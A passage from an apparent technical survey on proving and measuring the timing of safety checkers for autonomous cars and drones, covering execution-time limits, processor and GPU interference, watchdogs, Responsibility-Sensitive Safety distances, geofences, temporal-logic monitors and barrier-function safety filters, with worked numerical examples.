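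The time per instruction is the hard part to calculate. Processors keep copies of recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. Reading from it may take a few cycles, while reading from main memory can take a hundred or more. If analysts cannot prove that the data will be in the cache, they have to assume the slower read. Over a whole program, these assumptions can push the calculated time limit far above any running time that ever occurs.

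Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, shows how much the quality of such limits can vary within one program. The program belongs to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, and finds the car's position by fitting each lidar scan to a map. It has 100 milliseconds per scan. Takano first limited the amount of work and left the time for later. A scan has at most 2,000 points, the program compares each point with at most 64 nearby map cells, and it passes through the whole scan at most 31 times. This gives

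2,000 × 64 × 31 = 3,968,000 comparisons.

Takano then constructed an input that needs exactly this many, so the limit cannot be any lower. However, the program finds the nearby cells by searching a tree with up to 418,000 entries. The only proven limit on these searches is 25.9 billion visits, the total if every search visited every entry. The most demanding input that Takano found needed 12.2 million, about 2,100 times fewer. The proven limit is correct, but it is too high to give a useful time limit.

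These limits apply to Takano's rewrite of the program in the programming language Rust. The rewrite returns an error if a scan has too many points. If it finds a 65th map cell near a point, it keeps the first 64 and marks the result as unreliable. The original C++ program has no such cap and requests memory about 11 times per point in every pass. Any of these requests can stall, so the Rust version reserves all its memory beforehand. A safety layer could limit its work in the same way, by accepting at most a fixed number of objects and rejecting the plan if there are more.

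Limiting the amount of work does not by itself limit how long it takes. On the heaviest artificial inputs, the C++ version took up to 988 milliseconds and the Rust version up to 611, while the lightest took about 8 milliseconds in Rust. Takano also replayed a recorded drive through Istanbul with poor initial position estimates and a cropped map. The C++ version took longer than 100 milliseconds on 284 of the 501 scans that overlapped the map, while the Rust version never took more than 57. In a more realistic replay with a larger map and four parallel threads, the C++ version was late for only three or four scans per run, all while the car was recovering its lost position.

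### Measuring the limit

The alternative is to run the program many times, take the longest measured time and add a safety margin. The weakness of this method, according to *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025), is that the tests may never include the worst combination of input and processor state.

Even many tests prove little about rare events. Suppose a team sets a time limit in advance and 30,000 test runs all stay within it. If the runs are independent and typical of real driving, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 exceeds the limit. At ten checks a second, that still allows about one late check every 17 minutes on average.

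Engineers can try to go further with extreme-value statistics, which estimate rare long running times from the slowest ones observed. They choose a high threshold u, such as the time that only 5% of runs exceed, and fit a curve to the runs above it:

P(T > u + x, given T > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here T is the running time, x is the excess over the threshold, and the data determine σ, the scale of the tail, and ξ, which sets how slowly the tail falls off. The fitted curve gives a running time that only, for example, one run in a billion should exceed.

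The standard calculation requires independent runs, so Takano tested for independence before using it. The test repeatedly ran the same inputs on a processor core reserved for it. The correlation between nearby runs reached 0.74, whereas independent runs would have given about 0.03. Takano therefore discarded the extrapolation, although many of the fitted curves looked plausible. Independence is even less likely in traffic, where consecutive scenes resemble each other, as the bursts of late frames in Pony.ai's test cars suggest.

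*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) concludes that a single fixed limit is too pessimistic for driving software and that a measured maximum plus a margin can be too low. It suggests calculating the workload from the scene, for example from the number of objects, and using statistics only for the remaining variation. Takano's results give this some support. On a Raspberry Pi 4 without an operating system, the slowest run of any given input took at most 0.3% longer than the median run, although the heaviest input took 9.9 seconds, which is far too slow for the job.

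### When the checker shares a processor core

The limit on a program's running time assumes that it has the processor to itself. If several tasks share a core, the checker also has to wait for others. Many car computers use fixed-priority scheduling, in which the core always runs the task with the highest priority among those that are ready and interrupts any other. The time from when a task is ready to when it finishes is its response time R. Piper, Winter and colleagues (2015), in *Mitigating Timing Error Propagation in Mixed-Criticality Automotive Systems*, use the standard formula for the longest possible response time:

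R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

C is the task's own worst-case execution time. The sum covers every task with higher priority, where Tⱼ is how often that task repeats and Cⱼ is its worst-case execution time. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. An illustrative car computer might run these three tasks:

| Task | Priority | Repeats every | Worst-case execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | High | 5 ms | 1 ms |
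| Sensor input | Medium | 10 ms | 3 ms |
| Trajectory checker | Low | 20 ms | 6 ms |

R appears on both sides of the formula, so the calculation starts with the checker's own 6 milliseconds and repeats until the result stops changing:

6 + ⌈6/5⌉ × 1 + ⌈6/10⌉ × 3 = 6 + 2 + 3 = 11
6 + ⌈11/5⌉ × 1 + ⌈11/10⌉ × 3 = 6 + 3 + 6 = 15
6 + ⌈15/5⌉ × 1 + ⌈15/10⌉ × 3 = 6 + 3 + 6 = 15

The checker needs 6 milliseconds of computing but may take 15 to finish, which is still within its 20-millisecond deadline.

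This guarantee depends on the other tasks keeping to their time limits. If a fault makes the sensor task take 8 milliseconds once instead of 3, it uses 8 + 3 = 11 of the 20 milliseconds, and motor control uses 4. That leaves 5 milliseconds for the checker, which needs 6, so it finishes late even though nothing is wrong with it. This danger is common because designers usually give the highest priority to the task that repeats most often, which is not necessarily the most important one for safety.

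The operating system in AUTOSAR, the car industry's software standard, can give each task a time budget and stop any task that exceeds it. Protecting the checker this way requires monitoring every task that could delay it. Piper and colleagues propose monitoring only the critical tasks and measuring how long they have waited. Their method moves a critical task to the front of the queue as soon as further waiting would endanger its deadline.

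If motor control and the checker are the critical tasks in the example, the checker needs at most 8 milliseconds once the sensor task can no longer interrupt it, so it can wait 12 milliseconds and still finish on time. In the faulty case, it moves ahead of the sensor task after 12 milliseconds and finishes at 18 milliseconds, and the sensor task is late instead. In a test with seven cruise-control tasks, one of them critical, this method used 0.4% of the processor's time, compared with 5.9% for budgets on all the tasks that could delay the critical one.

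### Interference between cores

A checker with its own core doesn't have to queue for processor time, but programs on other cores can still slow it down because the cores on a chip usually share the largest cache and the path to main memory. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues measured this effect in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) by running image-processing programs alongside a program designed to load memory as heavily as possible.

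On one inexpensive four-core chip, an object-tracking program took up to 59% longer when another core wrote to memory continuously. The researchers then divided the shared cache between the two cores. With half the cache, the tracking program still took at least 63% longer, and with a quarter it took about 2.8 times as long as without interference. Dividing the cache leaves main memory shared, and programs with less cache use main memory more often.

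The slowdown depended heavily on the chip and the programs. When the other core read from memory instead of writing to it, giving the tracking program half the cache cut the slowdown from 28% to under 10%. On a more powerful chip from the same maker, the same program never slowed by more than 10%, even with an undivided cache. A localisation program that rarely used the shared cache hardly slowed at all. Small checkers may also slow down very little if their code and data fit in their core's private cache. For larger programs, a limit measured without interference can be far too low, and one that assumes maximum interference at every memory access may be too high to use.

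Chip designers can remove some of the uncertainty about timing in the hardware. In *CVA6-RT*, Zelioli, Reinwardt and colleagues (2026) modified an open-source processor so that software can turn part of its cache into ordinary fast memory with fixed access times. The modified processor responds to an interrupt in 12 clock cycles, which is a tenth of the original time and about what a simple microcontroller takes.

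### Graphics processors are harder to predict

A checker that runs a neural network may need the graphics processor, which the main system already uses for perception. A graphics processor has many compute units that work in parallel, and NVIDIA offers several ways to divide them between programs. Programs can still slow each other down even when each has its own units. According to *Mosaic* (2026), a small matrix calculation on a desktop graphics card took between 1.02 and 2.15 times as long when another program ran on different units, depending on what that program was doing.

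Part of the delay occurs on the way to the cache. Groups of compute units share ports that all their data must pass through. *A Runtime System for Mitigating Crossbar Port Contention on SM-Partitioned GPUs* (2026) found that when two programs run on separate units in the same group, they have to queue for these ports. Placing the programs in different groups avoids the queue but leaves each with fewer ports and less bandwidth. In tests on 14 graphics processors, the better arrangement depended on the programs and the chip.

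Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested whether one neural network can keep its deadlines while a second one runs beside it. They found the highest rate at which the first network ran without late results, then gradually increased the load from the second. On a data-centre graphics processor, with a hardware feature that divides both compute units and memory, a medium-sized network had almost no late results, but a large one had some.

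The Jetson Orin boards lack this feature, so the researchers used NVIDIA's Green Contexts, which reserve compute units but leave memory shared. On the smaller Orin Nano, this did not protect the first network, because the two networks together drew close to the board's 20-watt limit and the graphics processor dropped to about half its clock speed. On a larger board with a 50-watt limit, the first network met almost all its deadlines. Programs on one chip therefore share a power budget as well as memory, and a busy main system can slow the checker even if the two never use the same compute unit. Reserving units also reduces speed. With half of the Orin Nano's units, one large network processed 18 images a second instead of 33.

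Better scheduling reduces the number of late results. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) controlled when each program could start on a self-driving bus's graphics processor, based on its urgency, and cut the share of missed deadlines by 61% compared with the best earlier scheduler. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) analysed graphics tasks made up of steps that depend on one another, and reduced the worst-case completion time by up to 32.8%. The bus result helps the main system, but a check that has to work every time needs more than a lower rate of missed deadlines.

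### Delays between programs

Much driving software consists of separate programs that exchange messages through ROS 2, a widely used framework for robots. ROS 2 usually relies on DDS, a standard for passing data between programs. Both add delays that are easy to overlook. Yano and Azumi point out that ROS 2 has its own scheduler on top of the operating system's, and that DDS runs background tasks that compete for the same cores. The response-time formula has to include every task that can interrupt the checker, so a guarantee that omits these background tasks is wrong.

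The Munich supervisor does not run ROS 2 on its safety processor. Instead, a converter on the main computer translates the planner's messages for a lightweight version of DDS. Moller and colleagues still found that the time from sending a trajectory to receiving a verdict sometimes rose, particularly under heavy message traffic. The check itself stayed close to 1.1 milliseconds, but the time needed to deliver and unpack the message varied.

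Yano and Azumi describe two partial fixes. Each piece of ROS 2 code can run in its own operating-system thread, which makes the second scheduler unnecessary, and programs on the same computer can exchange data through shared memory without copying it. DDS would still handle messages between computers, including those from a planner to a supervisor on another chip.

### Detecting late results while driving

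If designers cannot rule out a late result, the vehicle has to notice it. The Munich supervisor includes a time safeguard for this purpose. In every cycle it tests whether

t − t_recv ≤ T_max

where t is the current time, t_recv is when the last valid trajectory arrived, and T_max is the longest permitted gap. If the gap is too long, the supervisor issues the same rejection as for an unsafe trajectory. It does not need to know whether the planner crashed, ran slowly or produced only invalid plans. Moller and colleagues tested the safeguard by inserting pauses into recorded data, and it detected them. The prototype only logs the violation, since the backup planner that should take over does not exist yet.

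A watchdog applies the same principle to any program. It is a timer, often in separate hardware, that the program must reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a restart or a safe state. Piper and colleagues' scheduling method can protect other tasks from a permanently stuck program but cannot repair that program, and they recommend using an external watchdog alongside the method.

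The checker can be late too, so it may need its own watchdog. *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, by Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, describes one for a "safety kernel", a small program that monitors regular signals from a vehicle's components and switches to simpler functions if the signals stop. A hardware observer monitors the processor's internal data connection. It starts a countdown when the processor fetches the safety kernel's first instruction and stops the countdown at the last instruction. The observer only reads the connection, so it does not slow the program down.

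The kernel took 6 milliseconds to evaluate 100 simple rules on a processor built from programmable logic, and at most 0.3 milliseconds on a 700 MHz Raspberry Pi. These figures are averages of 100 runs, not worst-case limits. The Raspberry Pi was fast enough for most uses, but its chip lacked the facilities the observer needs. The designers also admit that detecting a late safety kernel may not help much, because there may be no suitable response left.

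Watching each program separately can miss a delay that builds up across several. A planner may deliver a new trajectory exactly on schedule, but base it on lidar data that spent too long in earlier stages. The Munich time safeguard would not notice, because it measures when a trajectory arrives and not how old its data are. Peeck, Schlatow and Ernst, in *Online latency monitoring of time-sensitive event chains in safety-critical applications*, therefore monitor the whole chain from lidar to trajectory. They divide the permitted total delay into a deadline for each segment, including the messages between programs:

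d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ B

B is the total time allowed. If a segment exceeds its share, the monitor raises an alarm slightly before that segment's deadline, leaving time to supply a substitute result or cancel the output. The monitor added at most 86 microseconds per message in a system with a cycle of about 120 milliseconds.

Peeck and colleagues also allow some missed deadlines. A "weakly hard" guarantee, written (m, k), means that at most m results are late in any k consecutive cycles. With (2, 10), two results in any ten cycles may be late, possibly in a row. If the car plans every 100 milliseconds, it may have to follow an old plan for 200 milliseconds longer than usual, during which it travels 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. The designer has to include this distance in the safety margin.

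A weakly hard guarantee can rule out long bursts of late results, which a 99th-percentile limit cannot. For example, (1, 100) permits only one late result in any 100 consecutive cycles. Peeck and colleagues choose segment deadlines that would have met the guarantee in recorded data, and rely on the monitor to detect a violation. They do not prove that the software will meet the guarantee. They also note that the same number of late results may be harmless in one driving situation and dangerous in another.

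Yano and Azumi review methods that compare a program's progress with intermediate targets and warn before the deadline passes. The warning must leave enough time to stop safely, but warning too early causes unnecessary stops. According to their survey, choosing the right moment and guaranteeing that the emergency manoeuvre will then get enough computing time is still an open problem.

### A separate chip or part of a shared one?

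It is much easier to show that a checker finishes in time when it runs on a separate chip. The load on the main computer does not affect that chip's cores, memory or clock, so engineers can analyse the checker alone. Their analysis also stays valid when the main system's software changes. On a shared chip, a new perception network could use more memory bandwidth or power, so engineers would have to measure the checker's timing again.

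A separate chip for the checker adds cost, weight and power use, and it may stand idle most of the time. Yano and Azumi argue that full separation wastes resources that vehicles have little of. The chip also depends on messages from the main computer, and at Honda the connection between two chips had unpredictable delays. A time safeguard limits this risk, because the checker can reject the plan if no message arrives in time. A late message then causes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre, but the car doesn't continue with an unchecked plan.

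A small checker can work well on a shared processor when it has its own group of cores. *HiDVFS* (2026) describes a test on a Jetson Orin NX, whose eight cores form two groups of four. All cores in a group run at the same clock speed, so lowering it to save power for one program also slows the others in that group, however high their priority. With the critical task in one group and a heavy background load in the other, the task took about 10.1 milliseconds every time, varied by at most 0.15 milliseconds and never missed its deadline. The result is promising, but the test lasted ten seconds (200 cycles of 50 milliseconds), which is too short to reveal much about rare delays.

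The evidence favours running a last-line-of-defence check on a separate processor or on a safety island with its own memory. A check that needs a graphics processor will probably have to share one, and no published method guarantees the check's timing when it shares power and memory. A car can still use such a check if a small, independent checker treats a late answer as a rejection.

On a 27-gram drone, a safety layer on the flight controller has to share the processor with stabilisation. That microcontroller has only one core, so no other core can delay the check, and the response-time formula can show whether it finishes in time.

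## Which dangers can be checked with simple rules?

A rule takes little computation to check if it only compares a few known numbers, such as the distance to the car in front or a drone's distance from a boundary. The number of operations is fixed, so engineers can easily calculate the worst-case execution time, which is very short even on a slow processor. These rules can detect a car that follows too closely or runs a red light, or a drone that flies too fast or leaves its permitted area, but they cannot detect errors in the numbers they compare.

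### A minimum distance to the car in front

The best-known rules of this kind for cars are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, given reasonable assumptions about what other road users may do. No car can rule out every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

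The simplest RSS rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, may even speed up during that time, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. ρ is the response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does. a is the hardest acceleration the rear car might apply during that time, b_r is the braking it can count on, and b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

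*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rule allows any behaviour during the response time, because no real car can react instantly. The worst such behaviour is accelerating as hard as possible, so the formula uses that case.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 3 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s².

| | ρ = 0.1 s | ρ = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the response time | 2.0 m | 10.4 m |
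| Rear car's braking distance | 51.5 m | 57.8 m |
| Front car's braking distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Minimum distance | 28.5 m | 43.2 m |

The slower response requires 14.6 metres more road, or about 3.7 metres for every extra 100 milliseconds. Over 6 metres of this is extra braking distance, because the car may have gained more speed before it brakes. A lane filled with 4.5-metre cars spaced at these distances would carry about 2,180 cars an hour with the faster response and 1,510 with the slower one.

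The response time includes everything from the sensors to the brakes. With the Honda computer's 350-millisecond design budget, the minimum distance would be 37.6 metres, before counting the delay in the brakes. Zhao and colleagues' safety score uses the same relation between response time and distance.

### Why the check is cheap

If the computer stores the constants in advance, the formula needs about a dozen arithmetic operations per vehicle. A hundred vehicles need about 1,200 operations, which take 6 microseconds at 800 MHz even if each operation takes four clock cycles.

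The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles because RSS treats each one separately. Each vehicle that is too close sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules to make this possible. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front. The computer would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation.

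When the distance becomes too short, the car must brake at b_r or harder once the response time is over, and continue until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_f and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, also covers cars driving towards each other, where the two stopping distances add up. If both cars drive at 20 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², they need 107 metres between them with a response time of 0.1 seconds and 136 metres with 0.5 seconds.

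### What the distance rule assumes

The guarantee depends on the chosen values. A higher b_f makes the assumption safer but increases the distance. With no limit on the front car's braking, the car behind would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the distance in the example would rise from 28.5 to 53.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

The proof also assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. If we swap the values in the example, so the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero for a response time of 0.5 seconds, but the rear car needs about 2.4 metres because it gets closer to the front car before its stronger brakes take effect. A checker that used the car's true braking strength would need a different formula.

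The car's brakes may also not work as the formula assumes. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) considers devices that shut down parts of a car to protect it, for example when a battery cell gets too hot. The paper adds a forecast of when the car will lose its brakes. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² takes five seconds to stop. If it will lose its brakes in four seconds, it has to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time.

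RSS also limits which actions by hidden road users a car must plan for. For instance, a car may be allowed to drive as if no pedestrian will run out from behind a parked car. If a child does run out, the car may respond correctly as soon as the child comes into view and still hit the child, without having broken the rules.

### Fences and speed limits for drones

A geofence, such as the virtual fence in de Niza and colleagues' drone example, takes the same kind of arithmetic to check as RSS. For each straight edge, the drone must meet the stopping condition with an allowance for position error:

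d ≥ vT + v² / (2a) + e

where d is its distance from the edge, v is its speed towards the edge, T is the total delay, a is the braking it can count on, and e is the largest possible error in its position. A drone that flies towards an edge at 5 m/s with a 50-millisecond delay and brakes at 6 m/s² has to start braking 2.3 metres before the edge, plus e.

Storing each edge of a fence takes three numbers, two for its direction and one for its position. At four bytes per number, a fence with 20 edges takes 240 bytes, about 0.1% of the flight controller's 192 kilobytes of memory. If the permitted area has no inward corners, the drone must keep the required distance on the inner side of every edge. To stay out of a no-fly zone that also has no inward corners, the drone only needs to keep the required distance on the outer side of one edge. Checking a speed limit takes one comparison.

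Crewed and uncrewed aircraft already use such monitors. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues) describes a system for uncrewed aircraft in which separate monitors check for no-fly zones and for the risk of hitting the ground. Each can alert a higher-level module, which then switches to a suitable fallback. A safety filter can use the same inequality to correct a command instead of raising an alarm.

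A geofence check needs the drone's position but doesn't have to recognise any objects. If the position may be wrong by 3 metres, the drone in the example has to start braking 5.3 metres before the edge. A drone that estimates its position by adding up its own movements accumulates error over time, so a fixed margin eventually becomes too small.

### Rules about order and timing

Some rules depend on the order of events as well as on current values. Engineers can write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "within three seconds", and then translate them into a monitor.

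Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, did this for a car approaching a light that turns amber. X_C is the distance the car needs to stop gently, and X₀ is the greatest distance from which it can still cross before the light turns red. If X₀ is smaller than X_C, a car between the two can neither stop gently nor cross in time. The rule for this "dilemma zone" is

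always: if green(t − 1) and amber(t) and X₀ < d < X_C, then emergency braking at t + 1

where d is the distance to the stop line and t counts control cycles. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes gently at 3 m/s² after a 0.1-second delay, so X_C is 68.7 metres. If amber lasts three seconds and the width of the junction is ignored, X₀ is 60 metres. With ten cycles a second, the monitor runs as follows.

| Cycle | Stored colour | New colour | Distance | Result |
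|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Green | 68 m | No action |
| 2 | Green | Amber | 66 m | Emergency braking in the next cycle |
| 3 | Amber | Amber | 64 m | The rule no longer applies |

After each cycle, the new colour replaces the stored one, so the monitor holds only one colour at a time, which fits in two bits, however long the car drives. The rule applies in only one cycle, so another part of the software has to keep the emergency brake on.

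Rules about how long a condition has lasted also need only a fixed amount of memory. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a device that cuts a car's power if, for more than half a second, the car brakes hard while its motor is still driving it. At 100 checks a second, this rule needs only a counter that goes up to 50 and resets to zero whenever either condition ends.

### Why rules about the future need a buffer

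Suppose a car must brake in the same cycle as a collision warning or in one of the next two. When the warning arrives, the monitor cannot yet determine whether the car will brake in time. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) uses a queue in which each entry is true, false or "maybe". In every cycle, the monitor adds a new "maybe" and changes older ones to true or false where it can.

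| Cycle | Braking? | Entry for cycle 1 | Entry for cycle 2 | Entry for cycle 3 | Entry for cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Maybe | | | |
| 2 | No | Maybe | Maybe | | |
| 3 | No | False | Maybe | Maybe | |
| 4 | Yes | False | True | True | True |

If the warning came in cycle 1, the car broke the rule, but the monitor detects this only in cycle 3. If the warning came in cycle 2, the car braked just in time.

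According to Hebballi and colleagues, software monitors typically store a table with a row for each cycle that the rule spans and a column for each operator in the rule. A larger table takes more memory and more work per cycle. The warning rule has two operators. With a five-second deadline and 100 cycles a second, it spans 502 cycles by their method of counting, so its table has 1,004 entries. At two bits per entry, a hundred such rules would take about 25 kilobytes, or 13% of the flight controller's memory. At four clock cycles per update, updating all their entries in every cycle would take about a quarter of the controller's processor time. Better methods skip entries that are already settled.

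A designer can often avoid the buffer by rewriting the rule so that it refers to the past. For the warning rule, a counter can start at the first warning and return to zero when the car brakes. If the counter reaches the deadline, the car has broken the rule. The counter takes two bytes and detects the violation as early as the buffer would, but it does not give a separate result for each cycle.

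If a rule has no deadline, such as one requiring a drone to eventually land after a landing command, there is no limit on the number of open entries the monitor may have to keep in memory. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) therefore excludes unlimited lookahead from the part of its monitoring language that can run in constant memory.

Monitors can also run in hardware beside the processor, so they take none of its time. Hebballi and colleagues designed a circuit that handles any rule with up to 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 operators and time limits of 256 steps. It would occupy 0.55 square millimetres of a chip and process 1.25 billion observations a second. A 256-step limit lasts 0.2 microseconds at that rate, or 2.56 seconds with one observation per control cycle at 100 cycles a second. Engineers can load new rules without changing the circuit.

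*Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that developers have integrated two monitoring tools, R2U2 and Copilot, into aircraft. R2U2 can run rules about the future on programmable logic chips. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a hardware monitor on the super-ARTIS drone, with formal guarantees on its resource use.

### Measured running times

Hoffmann and colleagues measured an RSS checker on a Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful computer that also handled their test car's vision. The checker reads messages on the car's internal network, tests the RSS distances and whether the data behind them are recent enough, and deletes records once they are too old to matter. Summed over all types of data, recording new data took 207 microseconds on average and evaluating the rules took 81. The total of 0.29 milliseconds is about 0.3% of the 100-millisecond response time they assumed.

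Hoffmann and colleagues say the check uses less than 1% of the computer's processing capacity. That figure excludes the perception software that produces the list of objects. The times are averages over 2,000 runs, so they don't give a worst case. Even so, a processor ten times slower would need only about 3 milliseconds.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji's traffic-light monitor was much slower, taking 40 to 65 milliseconds from detecting the light to starting the response. It ran in simulation on a desktop PC with an NVIDIA graphics card. The rules need only a few comparisons, so almost all of this time must come from the surrounding software, which was written in Python and exchanged messages through ROS 2. The simulated car obeyed the lights in all 100 runs, at speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h.

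*Evaluation Time*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a test of a monitor on hardware closer to a small drone's, a 64 MHz microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of working memory. The monitor combines true-or-false inputs, and the engineers measured how its running time and program size changed with the number of inputs. Because the rule is so simple, they could construct the slowest case instead of searching for it. They set every input to false and joined them with "or", which forces the processor to examine each one.

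### When perception is wrong

All these checks rely on correct inputs. If perception misses a cyclist, an RSS checker never calculates the distance to the cyclist and so reports no violation. The check takes little computation because the perception system has already done the difficult processing.

Small position errors can also change how hard a car should brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car driving at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. An error of 5 metres, about 3% of the distance, can make the vehicle appear to be at the roadside instead of in the lane. The car should brake at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in the lane, but need not brake hard if it is at the roadside.

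The traffic-light monitor has similar problems. In 27 test runs without rain or fog, it measured distances to within 0.4 metres and found every relevant light up to 76 metres away. But within 25 metres it also treated lights for other lanes as relevant, and at less than 10 metres it made this mistake with three or four lights at a time. The dilemma-zone rule also depends on the perception system detecting the change from green to amber. If the camera loses the light for one cycle during the change, the stored colour is no longer green and the rule never applies.

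One reply is a majority vote among independent sensors, as in Werling and colleagues' pedestrian example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose such a vote among three separately developed sensing systems and allow for some joint failures. If each system misses a danger with probability p per hour and raises a false alarm with the same probability, the probability that the vote is wrong is at most

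6cp²

where c measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would if they were independent. For c = 1 and a target of one error in a billion hours, each system may make each kind of error about once in 77,000 hours. Developers could then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of driving instead of testing the whole on a billion.

The weak point is c. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a camera and a lidar rarely make the same mistake, because fog makes the camera miss objects but makes the lidar detect objects that aren't there. This is plausible, but measuring c directly would mean observing joint failures, which are so rare that it would take about as much driving as the method is meant to avoid. The car also has to carry and power three sensing systems. If the first two disagree, the vote has to wait for the third, so the response time in the RSS formula must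 allow for the slowest system.

Error margins take less computation, but they require a longer following distance. If the sensors may overestimate the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the checker has to assume 19 m/s instead of 20, which raises the minimum distance in the example from 28.5 to 31.0 metres. If they may also overestimate the distance by 10%, the measured distance must be at least 34.1 metres. Margins don't protect against objects that the perception system misses.

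Filtering out brief errors delays the detection of real dangers. Fraunhofer's monitor takes a majority vote over the last three readings of each input, so a single false reading has no effect, but a real danger must appear twice before the monitor detects it. At one reading every 100 milliseconds, this delay adds 3.6 metres to the minimum distance of 28.5 metres.

PerceptIn's radar brake avoids the problem by bypassing the vision software. The full RSS rules cannot bypass it, because they also require information about lanes and right of way that distance measurements alone do not provide.

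Castelino and colleagues propose comparing a car's perception with what other vehicles and roadside sensors detect. A cyclist the car had missed would then appear on the others' object lists but not on its own. They have not yet tested the idea, and it works only where enough connected sensors cover the same stretch of road. Doing the comparison on board takes computing power and network capacity, especially in heavy traffic. Roadside computers could do it instead, but their answers would arrive later. At 20 m/s, each extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds about 3.7 metres to the RSS distance.

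## Can a small processor correct unsafe commands in every control cycle?

A safety filter has to find the nearest safe command and send it to the motors before the control cycle ends. For a single obstacle, finding that command takes about 30 arithmetic operations, which any flight controller can manage. Filters that also account for the motors' limits, or plan several steps ahead, need far more computation. Some now run on drones of about 30 grams, but engineers had to simplify the calculations to make them fast enough, and most of the simplifications weaken the safety guarantee.

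### One drone and one obstacle

A control barrier function is a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive when the vehicle is safe. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, uses this one for a drone flying at constant height among round obstacles:

h = |p − p₀|² − d²

Here p is the drone's position, p₀ is the centre of the obstacle, and d is the smallest permitted distance between them. The function h is zero on the edge of a forbidden circle around the obstacle and positive outside it.

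As with a virtual fence, the filter has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. It therefore limits how fast h may fall, and it allows less the closer the drone gets:

h′ ≥ −αh

where h′ is the rate of change of h and α is a constant that the designer chooses. If h shrinks no faster than in proportion to its own size, it can get ever closer to zero but never becomes negative.

The filter controls the drone's acceleration u, but h′ = 2(p − p₀)·v depends only on position and velocity. To get a condition that contains u, the filter applies the same idea again, this time to the quantity ψ = h′ + αh. Requiring ψ′ ≥ −αψ gives

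h″ + 2αh′ + α²h ≥ 0

The acceleration appears in h″ = 2|v|² + 2(p − p₀)·u. The filter knows everything else from the current position and velocity, so the condition becomes a linear limit on the command:

A·u ≥ b, with A = 2(p − p₀) and b = −2|v|² − 4α(p − p₀)·v − α²h

If the main system's command u₀ meets this limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the nearest command that does is

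u = u₀ + A × (b − A·u₀) / |A|²

A points from the obstacle towards the drone, so the correction pushes the drone directly away from the obstacle, and no harder than necessary.

Suppose a drone flies forward at 2 m/s towards an obstacle whose centre is 3 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. The permitted distance d is 1 metre, α is 2 per second (Rahmadiansah's value), and the main system commands a forward acceleration of 1 m/s². Each pair of numbers in the table lists the forward component first, then the leftward one.

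| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| p − p₀ | (−3, −1) |
| h | 9 + 1 − 1 = 9 |
| A | (−6, −2) |
| b | −8 + 48 − 36 = 4 |
| A·u₀ | −6, which is below 4, so the command is unsafe |
| Correction | (−6, −2) × (4 + 6) / 40 = (−1.5, −0.5) m/s² |
| New command | (−0.5, −0.5) m/s² |

The drone brakes gently and moves to the right instead of speeding up. The calculation takes about 0.7 microseconds on the Crazyflie's 168 MHz flight controller, at four clock cycles per operation.

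### Several obstacles and limited motors

Each additional obstacle adds another linear limit, and a correction that satisfies one limit may break another. The motors add limits too, because they can only accelerate the drone so hard. The filter then has to solve a quadratic program:

minimise |u − u₀|², subject to Aⱼ·u ≥ bⱼ for every obstacle j and −u_max ≤ u ≤ u_max on each axis

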